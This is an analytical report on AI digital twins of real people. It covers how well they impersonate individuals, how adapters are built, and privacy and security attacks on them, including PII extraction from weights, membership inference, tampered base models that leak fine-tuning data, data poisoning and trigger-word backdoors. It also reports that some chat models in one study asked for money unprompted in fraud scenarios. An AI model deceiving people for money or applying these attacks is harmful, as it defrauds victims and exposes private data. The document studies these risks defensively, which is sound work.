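| Llama 3.1 8B | Adapter, largest data set | No | 42.1% |
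| Llama 3.1 8B | Adapter, largest data set | Yes | 44.4% |
| The real person | | | 70.5% |

Judges mistook the real person for an AI in about three chats out of ten, so the best system's pass rate of 44.4% should be compared with the real person's 70.5% rather than 100%. The small model matched the best large model with only 500 examples. Memory made no clear difference overall, since the gain from 42.1% to 44.4% is smaller than the margin of error.

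It is striking that the smaller, fine-tuned model did better, but the experiment does not show that fine-tuning always beats prompting. The adapters were trained on hundreds or thousands of examples, while the prompted models were given one short sample of the subject's style. The retrieval twin in the Personal Imitation Game, by comparison, received 50 passages of old messages for every reply. The base models also differed, and Shi and colleagues did not test the small model with prompts alone or fine-tune a large one.

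Prompted models were too polished and too enthusiastic. Fine-tuned models sounded more natural but sometimes changed the subject or their opinion mid-chat, perhaps because the real messages they were trained on often respond to events outside the conversation.

Newer models still seem to struggle to imitate a person's writing style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with consistent styles, put a sample of each reviewer's writing in the prompt and asked for a new text in the same style. Most of the models usually failed when software that distinguishes authors by their writing compared the results. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the sample.

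Such copying might still help a criminal, because a colleague is unlikely to suspect a phrase the sender often uses. Business email may also be easier to imitate than other writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models given a few samples from everyday authors struggled to imitate their writing, but Gupta and Ishihara report that the models in that earlier study did better with emails and news articles than with blogs and forums.

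A company also cannot rely on software to catch the forgeries. In the studies that Gupta and Ishihara review, simple prompts failed to get past authorship verification programs, but more strategic attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time.

None of these comparisons includes a twin built by tool orchestration. Such a twin takes its style from its prompt, so it most resembles the prompted models, which did worst in Shi and colleagues' experiment. But it can send messages from the person's real account, and a recipient who recognises the address has less reason to examine the wording.

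### Friends and strangers

An impersonator's success also depends on who is judging. Guo and colleagues put 60 questions to a volunteer and to five AI systems built from the volunteer's ten-year message archive. Half the questions were small talk and half asked for opinions. Seven acquaintances who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the answers by plausibility. Five strangers also ranked them, using only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographic details.

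The acquaintances ranked the volunteer's real answer first more often than any system's. The strangers did not, and they significantly preferred one system's answers to the real ones.

Acquaintances and strangers also favoured different builds. Acquaintances preferred an adapter combined with retrieval or memory to an adapter alone, and ranked systems without an adapter last. Among strangers, the system that beat the real person was a general model with a memory and no fine-tuning. This may be because general models give full, balanced answers, which fit a stranger's idea of an educated person, while acquaintances expect the short replies the volunteer actually gives.

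The best build for an attacker depends on the victim. Stolen documents and a general model may be enough to deceive a new supplier, but the finance director's adapter would be more useful for deceiving her deputy. Shi and colleagues found that how often the judge normally texted the subject mattered more than how close they were. Friends and even siblings had trouble spotting the AI if they rarely texted the person it imitated. This suggests that an old friend who writes to the finance director twice a year would be easier to deceive than an assistant who messages her every hour.

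The figures come from one volunteer and 12 judges. The statistical tests treat every comparison as independent, although the same few people made them all, which overstates how certain the results are. The general pattern is still believable, since someone who has never read a person's messages has nothing to compare a forgery with.

The subject's manner also varies with the audience. Wellyanto and colleagues built early versions of their twin from the author's WhatsApp messages alone, which were mostly to family, and these versions were polite and reserved. A version that used only his Tinder messages flirted aggressively. A twin built from the finance director's work email may therefore convince the accounts department but not her husband.

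### How long a stolen copy stays convincing

Nobody has directly measured how quickly a twin goes out of date. Guo and colleagues came closest by varying how much of the archive their best system could use, starting with the latest year and adding earlier ones. The overlap in words and phrases between the system's answers and the volunteer's grew until the system could use about eight years, then stopped growing and fell slightly.

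This suggests that very old messages add little. It does not show how well a twin would pass for its person if a thief had only the old messages. To test that, researchers would have to remove the most recent years of messages and see how soon acquaintances noticed.

Questions that require up-to-date knowledge can expose an outdated copy at once. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, judges consistently identified the AI when they asked about recent events, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their partner was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work because the models stayed in character.

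Those models had no access to live information. A thief can now connect a copied twin to web search, which would let it answer questions about the halftime show, but private events are harder to look up. An adapter on a thief's computer has no access to what was said at Tuesday's budget meeting, whereas somebody who has hijacked a twin connected to the finance director's mail and calendar may be able to find out. A question about this week's work is therefore a good test only for a copied twin.

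### Predicting answers to new questions

*TwinVoice* separately tests three abilities that concern what a person would say (consistency of opinion, memory and reasoning) and three that concern how they would say it (choice of words, tone and sentence structure). The models receive part of a person's history, then either choose that person's real reply from four options or write a reply themselves. The material includes public posts and group chats by real people, but also speeches by characters in novels.

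On average, the models did best at choosing words and keeping opinions consistent, and worst at tone and remembering personal details. The benchmark's abstract lists sentence structure, not tone, as a weak point, so only the weakness in memory is clear. Writing a reply was much harder than recognising one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-5 picked the real reply 71% of the time, but a judging model matched the replies GPT-5 wrote to the right person only 49% of the time.

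People also found the task hard. On 50 questions about social media posts, the majority vote of three human annotators was right 66% of the time and GPT-5 60%, a difference of three questions. The annotators did not know the people concerned, so the result is weak evidence of whether a twin would fool a friend.

The format may partly explain the good result for opinions, since a model can find the right reply among four by ruling out the other three. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins of participants in a US survey panel by putting each person's answers to more than 500 questions into the prompt of a general model, usually GPT-4.1. The twins and the people they modelled then took part in 19 new studies, with 164 measured outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation. Science Advances has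 since published the work, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

| Information about the person in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answers and the twin's, as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one sixth of the scale and the accuracy is 0.83. By this measure, adding hundreds of a person's answers to basic facts such as age, income and religion barely improved the twin's accuracy.

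Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. It would be 1 if the twins tracked the differences between people perfectly and 0 if they did not track them at all. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Adding the personal answers did raise the correlation. Suppose two people of similar background answer 2 and 4. Twins built from demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins built from the full data might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

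Peng and colleagues also found that the twins answered more like the same model with no personal information than like the people they represented. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also tended to give correct facts that their subjects did not know, and to make more rational choices. Neither other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, nor a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data did markedly better.

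These results may make twins look worse than they are. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome on the real answers of up to 650 participants. Even with that advantage, the model's correlation stayed below 0.29, so the 500 answers probably contain too little information to predict the new ones. A twin built from years of someone's emails on the same kind of question has better evidence.

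More relevant information does help with some questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and surveyed them. In the latest version of the study, they put all this into the prompt of Claude Opus 5.5. The simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers to questions about matters such as politics, religion and family, compared with 60.4% when the model had only demographic facts. When asked again two weeks later, the participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Interviews and surveys can therefore close much of the gap that Peng and colleagues described, at least for attitudes.

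The improvement did not extend to decisions about money. Park and colleagues had the participants play five economic games with real payments, such as choosing whether to keep a sum or share it. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations with the full interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Simulations with only demographic facts missed by 0.27, which is not significantly different, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21, so the choices were not random.

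### The right voice and the wrong decision

A subject usually leaves far more evidence of style than of judgement. The finance director opens nearly every email curtly, but she may have decided only once in six years whether to keep supplying a customer close to bankruptcy. When that decision comes up again, her twin has little evidence of how she would decide, so the general model makes the decision and words it as she would.

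One of Guo and colleagues' questions is a small example of this. Asked whether big or smaller cities appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities. The fine-tuned twin replied casually that it was a tough one and that both had their appeal. Its tone suited a chat, but it gave no preference.

This weakness hardly matters in fraud by message, because the attacker has already decided what the message should achieve and only needs it to sound right. A twin can write "Norvik has changed banks, please pay today" without understanding how the finance director thinks. One or two short emails also leave little room for the repetition that exposed the twin in the Personal Imitation Game.

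Models may help write such messages. Every model that Shi and colleagues tested eventually took part in scenarios involving financial deception. In one example, a prompted model posed as a son or daughter who had been in a car crash, mentioned the car the parents had helped to buy, and asked for help with more than $2,000 of medical bills. Many of the models refused when asked directly for such a message, but some asked for money unprompted once given the name of a payment account. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Because the example used a prompted model with a store of memories, a criminal could attempt the same fraud with stolen messages, without stealing a twin.

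A twin's poor judgement matters more when the attacker wants to know or influence a decision. A thief might question a copy of the finance director's twin to learn what she would approve, which is the danger the TrendAI study associates with its "mindset" layer. The results of Peng and colleagues and of Park and colleagues suggest that the twin would often answer like any sensible finance director rather than this particular one. Her written rule about payments above €50,000 would be more useful to the thief. Records of her past approvals might also allow better predictions than surveys and interviews do, but none of these studies compared a twin's decisions with those its subject made at work.

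If the company instead lets the twin make decisions itself, colleagues who are used to its odd decisions may mistake one caused by a forged document for an ordinary error, especially if it is in the finance director's usual words. To catch either kind of error, the company would have to give her some of the same cases and compare her decisions with the twin's.

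## Second Me: a twin trained into model weights

Mindverse's *Second Me*, released in 2025, is open-source software that lets people train a twin of themselves on their own computer. The company assures users that their information will "remain local and completely private". WeClone, a similar open-source project, trains twins on chat logs. A Second Me twin stores much of what it has learned about its subject in model weights, so an attacker can steal the weights file as well as query the model. Most experiments on these attacks used ordinary fine-tuned models that don't imitate anyone, but such models store their training data in the same way.

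### From notes to training examples

Second Me starts with the user's documents, such as notes exported as plain text. A general language model extracts the people and things they mention and writes a biography of the user. It also turns the material into three kinds of training example: questions and answers about the user, short requests from the user rewritten to include relevant background, and an expert's answers to the user with the feedback the user might give.

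For the finance director, one training example might be a question about when Norvik gets paid. Another might pair "Answer Norvik" with a fuller request that mentions the 30-day terms. In a third, an expert drafts an offer of early payment and she rejects it.

Shi and colleagues trained their models on replies that people had sent, whereas another model writes much of Second Me's training text. The twin can therefore learn that model's mistakes about the person it imitates. WeClone stays closer to the original words. According to its *Data Preprocessing*, it joins messages that one person sends within a set time into a single sentence, then forms question-and-answer pairs. WeClone's *Hardware Requirements* lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about seven billion weights, as the default base model. Second Me mostly uses models from the same family.

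In Mindverse's own tests, which were scored by language models, the twin did best when the examples came from varied sources and included detailed reasoning in a fixed format. Mindverse believes, based on case studies with people, that these scores underestimate the twin, though as the developer it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The scores also don't measure confidentiality, because a twin can score well by repeating its training data accurately.

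Accurate repetition was the aim. *AI-native Memory* (2024), an earlier design paper from Mindverse, describes the personal model as a compression of the user's raw data "as lossless as possible". It notes that giving each user a separate model prevents one person's twin from leaking another user's data, but that the security of the model itself still needs attention.

### The size of an adapter

Both projects train adapters by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way to make one. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns two much thinner matrices, B and A. When the model runs, the software multiplies them and adds the result to W:

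W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product, BA, is the same size as W, but the adapter stores only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in W. The low rank limits how the adapter can change W. At rank 1, every row of BA would be a multiple of the same list of numbers, and a higher rank allows more varied changes.

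An adapter for 64 such matrices has about 4.2 million numbers and takes up about 8 MB at two bytes each, so the finance director's adapter would fit in an email attachment. The base model's seven billion weights take up 14 GB, roughly 1,700 times as much. Mindverse's first experiments suggested that a LoRA adapter on a model of this size was enough to hold one user's memory.

### What a thief would have, and what would be missing

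An adapter is useless without its base model, but this rarely stops a thief. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an adapter's metadata or description usually names the base model. If that model is public, the thief can download it and question the twin without limits or logs. Some builders merge the adapter into the base model, which makes a far larger file that runs on its own.

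The adapter gives a thief neither the finance director's accounts nor her documents, but a Second Me installation also contains the documents. According to Second Me's *FAQ*, the program's data folder contains a vector store, and the software saves intermediate results so that users don't have to pay for the same processing again. An intruder would gain more by copying the whole folder than by looking for the adapter, because the weights reproduce only part of what the documents contain. In Second Me as people actually install it, stealing the documents may therefore do more harm than stealing the weights.

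Keeping all data on the user's computer protects it from a careless cloud provider, but Second Me does not always keep it there. When a local model is too weak to extract information or write the biography, Second Me recommends a cloud service such as OpenAI's, which would then receive material from the user's documents. Users can also put their twin on a network, where other people and programs can question it with permission.

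Encrypting the files takes little effort and protects them if a laptop is lost. It does not stop malware on a running computer, because the software has to decrypt the weights to use them. A company can instead host the twin on a server and give colleagues only its answers, so nobody needs a copy of the adapter. The company then has to run and guard the server, and the subject has to trust whoever administers it. Hosting also leaves the twin exposed to anyone with permission to ask it questions.

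According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, there were no confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025. But weights have leaked. Those of Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in 2023, days after Meta began sharing them with researchers, and in early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both leaks apparently began with people who had authorized access to the files, which is a good argument for hosting models rather than distributing their weights. The absence of confirmed thefts is less reassuring for personal twins, because copying leaves the original file in place and a private owner may never notice it.

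### Recovering personal details from the weights

Christopher Chen, an AI engineer and patent practitioner, trained a twin on private chat history and later retired it. *TwinLlama-3.1-8B-Clean* (Chen, 2026), which describes the twin's replacement, reports that the old twin "reliably recited" Chen's real name and school.

A name and a school are easy to find elsewhere. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether an attacker could recover less public details about a particular person. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, added invented people with invented personal details, and extended each question into a longer conversation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations. Because the details were invented, the model could not have learned them before fine-tuning.

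In the hardest version of the attack, the attacker knows only a name. Suppose it is Anna Berg, and the attacker wants her date of birth. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a sentence, "The date of birth of Anna Berg is", and calculates how likely the model is to continue with each of many possible dates. Some dates are likely after any name, so the attacker repeats the calculation without hers and subtracts:

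score(C) = log P(C | "The date of birth of Anna Berg is") − log P(C | "The date of birth is")

Here C is a candidate date and P is its probability. If 1 January has a probability of 2% with or without the name, it scores 0. If 14 March has a probability of 0.5% with the name and 0.05% without it, it scores log 10, or about 2.3. The attacker therefore guesses 14 March first, even though 1 January is more likely.

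Standard search methods keep only the most likely beginnings of an answer, so they can discard the right answer too early. A model may assign "12/1" a higher probability than "12/3" even though the complete answer "12/31" is more likely than "12/11". Furukawa and Oprea therefore extended many more partial answers before removing any.

With only a name, their method found the following details in the model trained on medical conversations.

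| Detail | Correct answer among first 5 guesses | Correct answer among first 50 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| City | 2.5% | 15.7% |
| Date of birth | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These rates are low for an attacker who needs one correct answer. They also include some lucky guesses, since email addresses often contain the person's name and a model can guess a big city, although the researchers excluded New York and Los Angeles to limit this. Furukawa and Oprea found that even limited knowledge of a person's circumstances, such as their symptoms, could substantially improve the results, and a thief who targets a finance director will usually already know a good deal about her.

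A twin may be more exposed than these models in one respect. Standard fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reproduce answers rather than questions, so the researchers put the personal details in the assistant's answers. In a twin trained on real correspondence, the answers are everything the subject wrote. However, the experiment changed all the model's weights, and an adapter with far fewer weights might leak less.

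The attack requires the probabilities of possible continuations, which many services do not show. Someone who steals the adapter can calculate them on their own computer. Theft therefore makes extraction easier, and hosting the twin makes both harder.

Builders can also remove personal details before training. WeClone's *Data preprocessing* lists phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers and place names among the things the software deletes by default, and warns that it may miss some. The list does not include personal names. Even a perfect filter would leave in a sentence about a colleague's divorce or a planned redundancy. Users can add forbidden words, and the software then drops every sentence that contains one, but a finance director's twin trained without any sentence containing "salary" would be of limited use to her.

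Chen trained the replacement twin's rank-16 adapter only on material based on Chen's public or self-owned technical writing, and used the version from before its errors on unseen text began to rise. In 13 attempts to extract private facts, the model revealed no real email address, phone number, employer, school or given name. When asked for its name, it gave an invented one. This was a small test by the developer, and it mostly confirmed that a model cannot recite facts that were kept out of its training. Because the new twin supplies only a style, Chen recommends pairing it with retrieval for the facts, which means putting them in a document store that needs its own protection.

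### Testing whether a document was used

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a document tries to determine whether it was in the training data. If a journalist obtains a supposed memo about the sale of the pump company, evidence that the finance director's twin was trained on it would suggest that the memo is genuine.

The usual test for whether a text was in the training data measures how well the model predicts it. A model predicts passages it has trained on more accurately, but it also predicts ordinary sentences well. Ran and colleagues corrected for this by running the same text through the base model. If only the fine-tuned model predicts a memo well, the memo was more likely in its training data, whereas a memo that both models predict well is probably just conventional.

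They tried 15 versions of this attack on adapters for three older models. Each adapter had been trained on 8,000 to 10,000 news articles, chatbot conversations or medical exam questions. They tested whether each version could distinguish 512 of these items from 512 similar ones that were not in the adapter's training data.

The researchers measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen item from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. After three passes through the training data, the best attacks on adapters for the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 reached 0.765 for news, 0.721 for conversations and 0.775 for exam questions. Comparing with the base model had raised the exam figure from 0.689. The earlier work suggesting that LoRA adapters were safe from membership inference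 had tried only one attack.

A test with an AUC of 0.775 still gives weak evidence about a single memo. It might correctly flag 70% of the training documents and wrongly flag 30% of the others. At those rates, if a thief ran it on 1,000 memos, 10 of which had been used in training, it would flag 7 of those 10 and 297 of the other 990.

The risk grows with longer training. After ten passes over the training data, the best attacks on Llama 2 came close to an AUC of 1. By then the models had begun to do worse on new text, which is normally a reason to stop earlier, but a builder who wants the twin to memorise as much of its subject's life as possible has a reason to continue.

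Ran and colleagues also found two defences. One is dropout, which switches off a random share of the adapter's numbers at each step of training so that the model relies less on any particular detail. Switching off 95% of them lowered the best attack's AUC by up to 0.154 and left the model about as useful. The other is to fine-tune fewer parts of the model. On the news articles, an adapter that changed only one kind of layer in Llama 2 lowered the AUC from 0.765 to 0.585 and slightly reduced accuracy. However, none of the training data was one person's correspondence, and a twin needs many of the details that these defences suppress.

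### Base models that give up later training data

The publisher of a base model can tamper with it so that it leaks the data its users later fine-tune it on. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, using their own copies of four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights.

The researchers first trained each model to obey a special instruction, which asked it to repeat verbatim a user's query from the training data that began with a particular word. If no query began with that word, the model had to say so. Then, acting as an unsuspecting developer, they fine-tuned the tampered model on 5,000 new examples. When they gave the instruction again, the model produced queries from the new data. Over 99% of these queries had not been in the data used to teach it the instruction.

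By then, the attacker needed only permission to ask questions, not access to the weights. Suitable first words were also easy to find, because people begin their queries in similar ways. One public collection of 50,000 queries had only 797 different first words. In the most successful realistic test, Zhang and colleagues recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries exactly, and 94.9% when they knew the first words in advance.

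Untampered models also leaked under the same instruction, but less. On a 100-point measure of how closely the output matched real queries, the best of ten attempts on Qwen2.5-7B scored 27 without tampering and between 64 and 69 with it. The tampered model scored the same as the original on a standard test of general knowledge, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the tampering.

The queries in these experiments were users' messages to a chatbot. In a twin trained on correspondence, the queries would be the messages the subject replied to. The attack would therefore expose what suppliers and colleagues wrote to the finance director, and they may not know she has a twin.

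The attack works because several common training programs adjust the weights by default to reproduce queries as well as answers. A builder can turn this off, which should remove most of what the attack depends on. The twin would probably lose little, since it mainly needs to learn its subject's replies. Other defences did worse in the researchers' tests. Checking the model beforehand with an ordinary request for training data did not reliably reveal the tampering, and further fine-tuning did not remove it without making the model much less useful.

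Downloading a base model from its official page protects a builder against altered copies, but not against a dishonest publisher. Zhang and colleagues did the tampering in their study themselves, so their results are not evidence that anyone has tampered with the official versions that Second Me and WeClone use. Even if the base model had been altered, a twin that only its subject can question would be safe from this attack unless somebody stole it.

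### Copying a twin through its answers

A thief who cannot get the files can question the twin and train a new model on its answers. AI researchers call this distillation when they use a large model to teach a smaller one. The thief does not need to know how the twin was built, so twins that use retrieval or tools are exposed too.

A thief may not need to ask a twin many questions to make a useful copy. One of Shi and colleagues' impersonators learned from only 500 examples, and a thief who asked 40 questions a day could collect that many in less than two weeks. The copy would probably be worse than an impersonator trained on real messages, because it would also learn the twin's mistakes, such as overusing a favourite phrase.

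The company can limit how many questions each person asks and look for users who work through unrelated topics. A strict limit would also hinder a new colleague with many legitimate questions, and a patient thief could stay below it or split the questions among several accounts. Restricting who may question the twin, as Gelfand and colleagues advise, is more effective.

Many people could train a copy without querying the twin. A supplier who has corresponded with the finance director for years may have hundreds of genuine replies, which are better training data than the twin's answers. Limiting the twin's answers doesn't prevent copying from those replies, so the threat from copying by query is greatest where the twin answers people who have never corresponded with its subject.

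### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also change what the twin learns. How easy this is depends on how the software makes its training examples.

A chat-based system like WeClone trains the twin to produce the subject's replies, which an outsider cannot write. But an outsider can send the messages that the subject replies to, and might exploit the way the software joins them. Suppose an attacker asks the finance director, "Are you free at one?" and, a minute later, "And suppliers can change bank details by email, right?" She reads only the first and answers "Yes". If the software merges the two questions, the training data will contain her apparent approval of both. One such example among thousands would probably have little effect, but an attacker could repeat the trick.

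Second Me gives a planted document more influence because it trains on questions and answers generated from the user's files. A forged memo that allows changes to bank details by email could become several training examples, each worded differently but giving the forger's answer. The user sees a normal folder of notes and may never read the generated examples.

A more careful attacker can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular word or phrase appears. For example, the twin might answer questions about payments correctly unless the message contains a certain invoice code. Zhang and colleagues review research in which altering a small part of the training data was enough to create such backdoors.

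It helps to train only on mail from the subject's "sent" folder, exclude shared folders that others can edit, and have the subject read a sample of the examples. None of these is a complete defence. If 20 of 10,000 examples were forged, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 82% of the time, and reading everything would take days.

Poisoned weights are harder to fix than a vector store containing a forged file. After finding the forgery, the company has to train a new adapter without it, because the false rule isn't stored in any single weight of the old one. If the company keeps earlier adapters, it can quickly return to one trained before the forgery, but each saved adapter is another file that could be stolen.

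### Differential privacy

The defences so far reduce leaks without guaranteeing a limit. Differential privacy does guarantee one, by restricting how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible trained models,

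P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. If ε is 1 and δ is practically zero, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. Someone who is 50% sure that the twin trained on a certain memo could then become at most 73% sure by studying the weights.

Differentially private training caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise to every adjustment of the weights. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially about facts that occur only once or twice in the training data. Ran and colleagues compared differential privacy with dropout and weight decay, which discourages large weights. Only dropout reduced membership inference while keeping the model useful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, differential privacy could not stop attackers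 from extracting queries without substantially damaging the model.

Differential privacy also suits a twin badly because its guarantee covers a single record, and the finance director has mentioned Norvik's payment terms in 200 emails. An ε of 1 for one email becomes an ε of 200 for all 200 together, which guarantees effectively no protection.

The builder can instead count everything that involves one person as a single record. This could protect a supplier whose messages appear in the training data, though it requires more noise. It cannot protect the finance director herself, because the model would then come out nearly the same without any of her data and so would not be her twin.

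### Erasing a person from the weights

The European right to erasure applies to an adapter only if its weights count as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because they contain only fragments of language and the relationships between them.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, from the weights or by querying the model, is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case. The board also concluded that models designed to provide information about the people in their training data cannot be anonymous. One of its examples, a model fine-tuned on somebody's recordings to mimic their voice,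 closely resembles an adapter trained to write like the finance director.

The position of the people who wrote to her is less clear, because the twin is not meant to reproduce them. It may depend on tests like Furukawa and Oprea's. It may also depend on *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that data without names need not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people concerned. That could help a company that receives an unlabelled adapter, but it is unlikely to help one that runs a twin under its subject's name.

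If a former supplier asks the pump company to erase his messages, the company can delete them from a vector store immediately. To remove them from an adapter, it has to delete them from the training data and retrain the adapter. Judging by Shi and colleagues' estimate, this may cost only a few dollars for a twin, whereas retraining a large commercial model would be extremely expensive. The company would still have to find every message.

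Retraining without the deleted messages can fail to remove them. Second Me reuses earlier results to save money, so an example generated from a deleted message might be used to train the new adapter. The company therefore has to delete those results too, along with old adapters and backups. It can then check for leftovers with membership inference, which compares how well the new adapter and the base model predict the deleted messages. A large difference would mean that something had been missed. The company can't run this check on a copy on somebody else's computer.

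## Model files of real people shared in public

The best evidence of what happens once a person's likeness becomes a portable file comes from image generators, models that make pictures from text. Since 2022, hobbyists have trained tens of thousands of adapters that make a generator depict a particular real person, and have shared them online. These adapters encode the person's face and body but not how the person speaks, writes or makes decisions, so they are not twins. But most of them are LoRA adapters, like those that Second Me and WeClone train, and they are just as easy to copy.

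### Counting the files

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) searched two AI model-sharing websites: Civitai, which specialises in image generation, and Hugging Face, which hosts models of every kind. Civitai users label the files they upload, and the researchers collected every model labelled "Celebrity". An initial check had shown that nearly all such models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, usually named in the model's title.

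By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since Civitai opened in November 2022. Four fifths were labeled LoRA. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an image model that takes few resources to adapt. They were still growing in December, when users uploaded almost 2,400.

Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the women were actors or musicians. Further down the list, "celebrity" included less famous people. More than 1,000 models also had an Instagram label, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

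The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Flux and of Stable Diffusion, an older family of image models, on both sites. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197.

Many uploaders wrote that they had made such a file with as few as 20 pictures, though some of the most popular models used about 200. One online tutorial promised a finished adapter in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 GB of graphics memory, which expensive gaming machines have. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from the uploaders and tutorials and did not train an adapter themselves.

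The researchers did not generate any images either, for ethical reasons, so the study cannot show how good the likenesses were or how often people used them for pornography. About 15% of the celebrity models were labeled "sexy" and well under 1% were labeled "nude". These labels probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet.

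Wagner and Cetinic (2025) reached a similar total in a separate count. Their paper, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reports 33,804 adapters on Civitai labelled in the site's data as depicting a real person, about 15% of all its adapters. To identify these people, they gave the cleaned-up file names and labels to three language models. They kept an answer only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender, which left 8,243 people. The method works only for people with a public record, so it would have missed an adapter of somebody like the finance director.

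Such adapters may well exist. Civitai once let users offer a reward for a model of a person they named. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one request for a private person with no significant online presence.

### What Civitai banned

For years Civitai's rules mainly governed the pictures on its pages. An uploader could offer a model of an actress as long as the sample pictures were not sexual, and Civitai could not see what people made after downloading it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) pointed out that users could easily combine a celebrity's model with a pornographic one, although the site's guidelines forbade the result.

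Companies that process card payments applied most of the pressure that changed this. Civitai first stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site also cited new rules in the United States and Europe. Hawkins and colleagues welcomed the ban in an update to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), and said the site would remove all 35,000 models in their study.

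By then it was too late to remove the copies people had downloaded. The celebrity models had an average of 433 downloads each, and the average is still about 390 without the top 100. Deleting a listing removes the website's copy and stops new downloads from that page, but a file already on somebody's computer still runs there without contacting Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic conclude that files released in this way "cannot be fully recalled".

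### Where the deleted models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and some users used that time to build an archive. They organised on the chat service Discord, and some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

Wagner and Cetinic supplied a list of at least 50,000 models that Civitai had deleted. By July 2025, over 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The list contains many more models than either study had counted around the start of the year, but another five months of uploads at December's rate would have brought the total to roughly 46,000.

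The reposted files had names such as "Test model", so an actress who searched Hugging Face for her own name would have found nothing. The archivists ran a separate website where anyone could enter a model's old name, old address or hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents, and the same for every identical copy) and get a link to the new copy. 404 Media found the copies by entering the researchers' data into that website.

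The models were still on Hugging Face more than a week after the report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It is unclear whether they broke the site's rules. Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a Hugging Face policy against content published without "the explicit consent of the people represented", but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions.

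At least one in ten of the models survived. That figure covers only what volunteers had reposted to one site in about two months, and nobody can count the copies on private computers. The ban did stop casual visitors to Civitai from finding these models there. There seems to be no later count, so it is unclear how many remain on Hugging Face in December 2026.

Hugging Face could block new uploads whose hashes are on a list. This would stop careless reposting, but changing a single character of the description stored in a file changes its hash without affecting how the model works.

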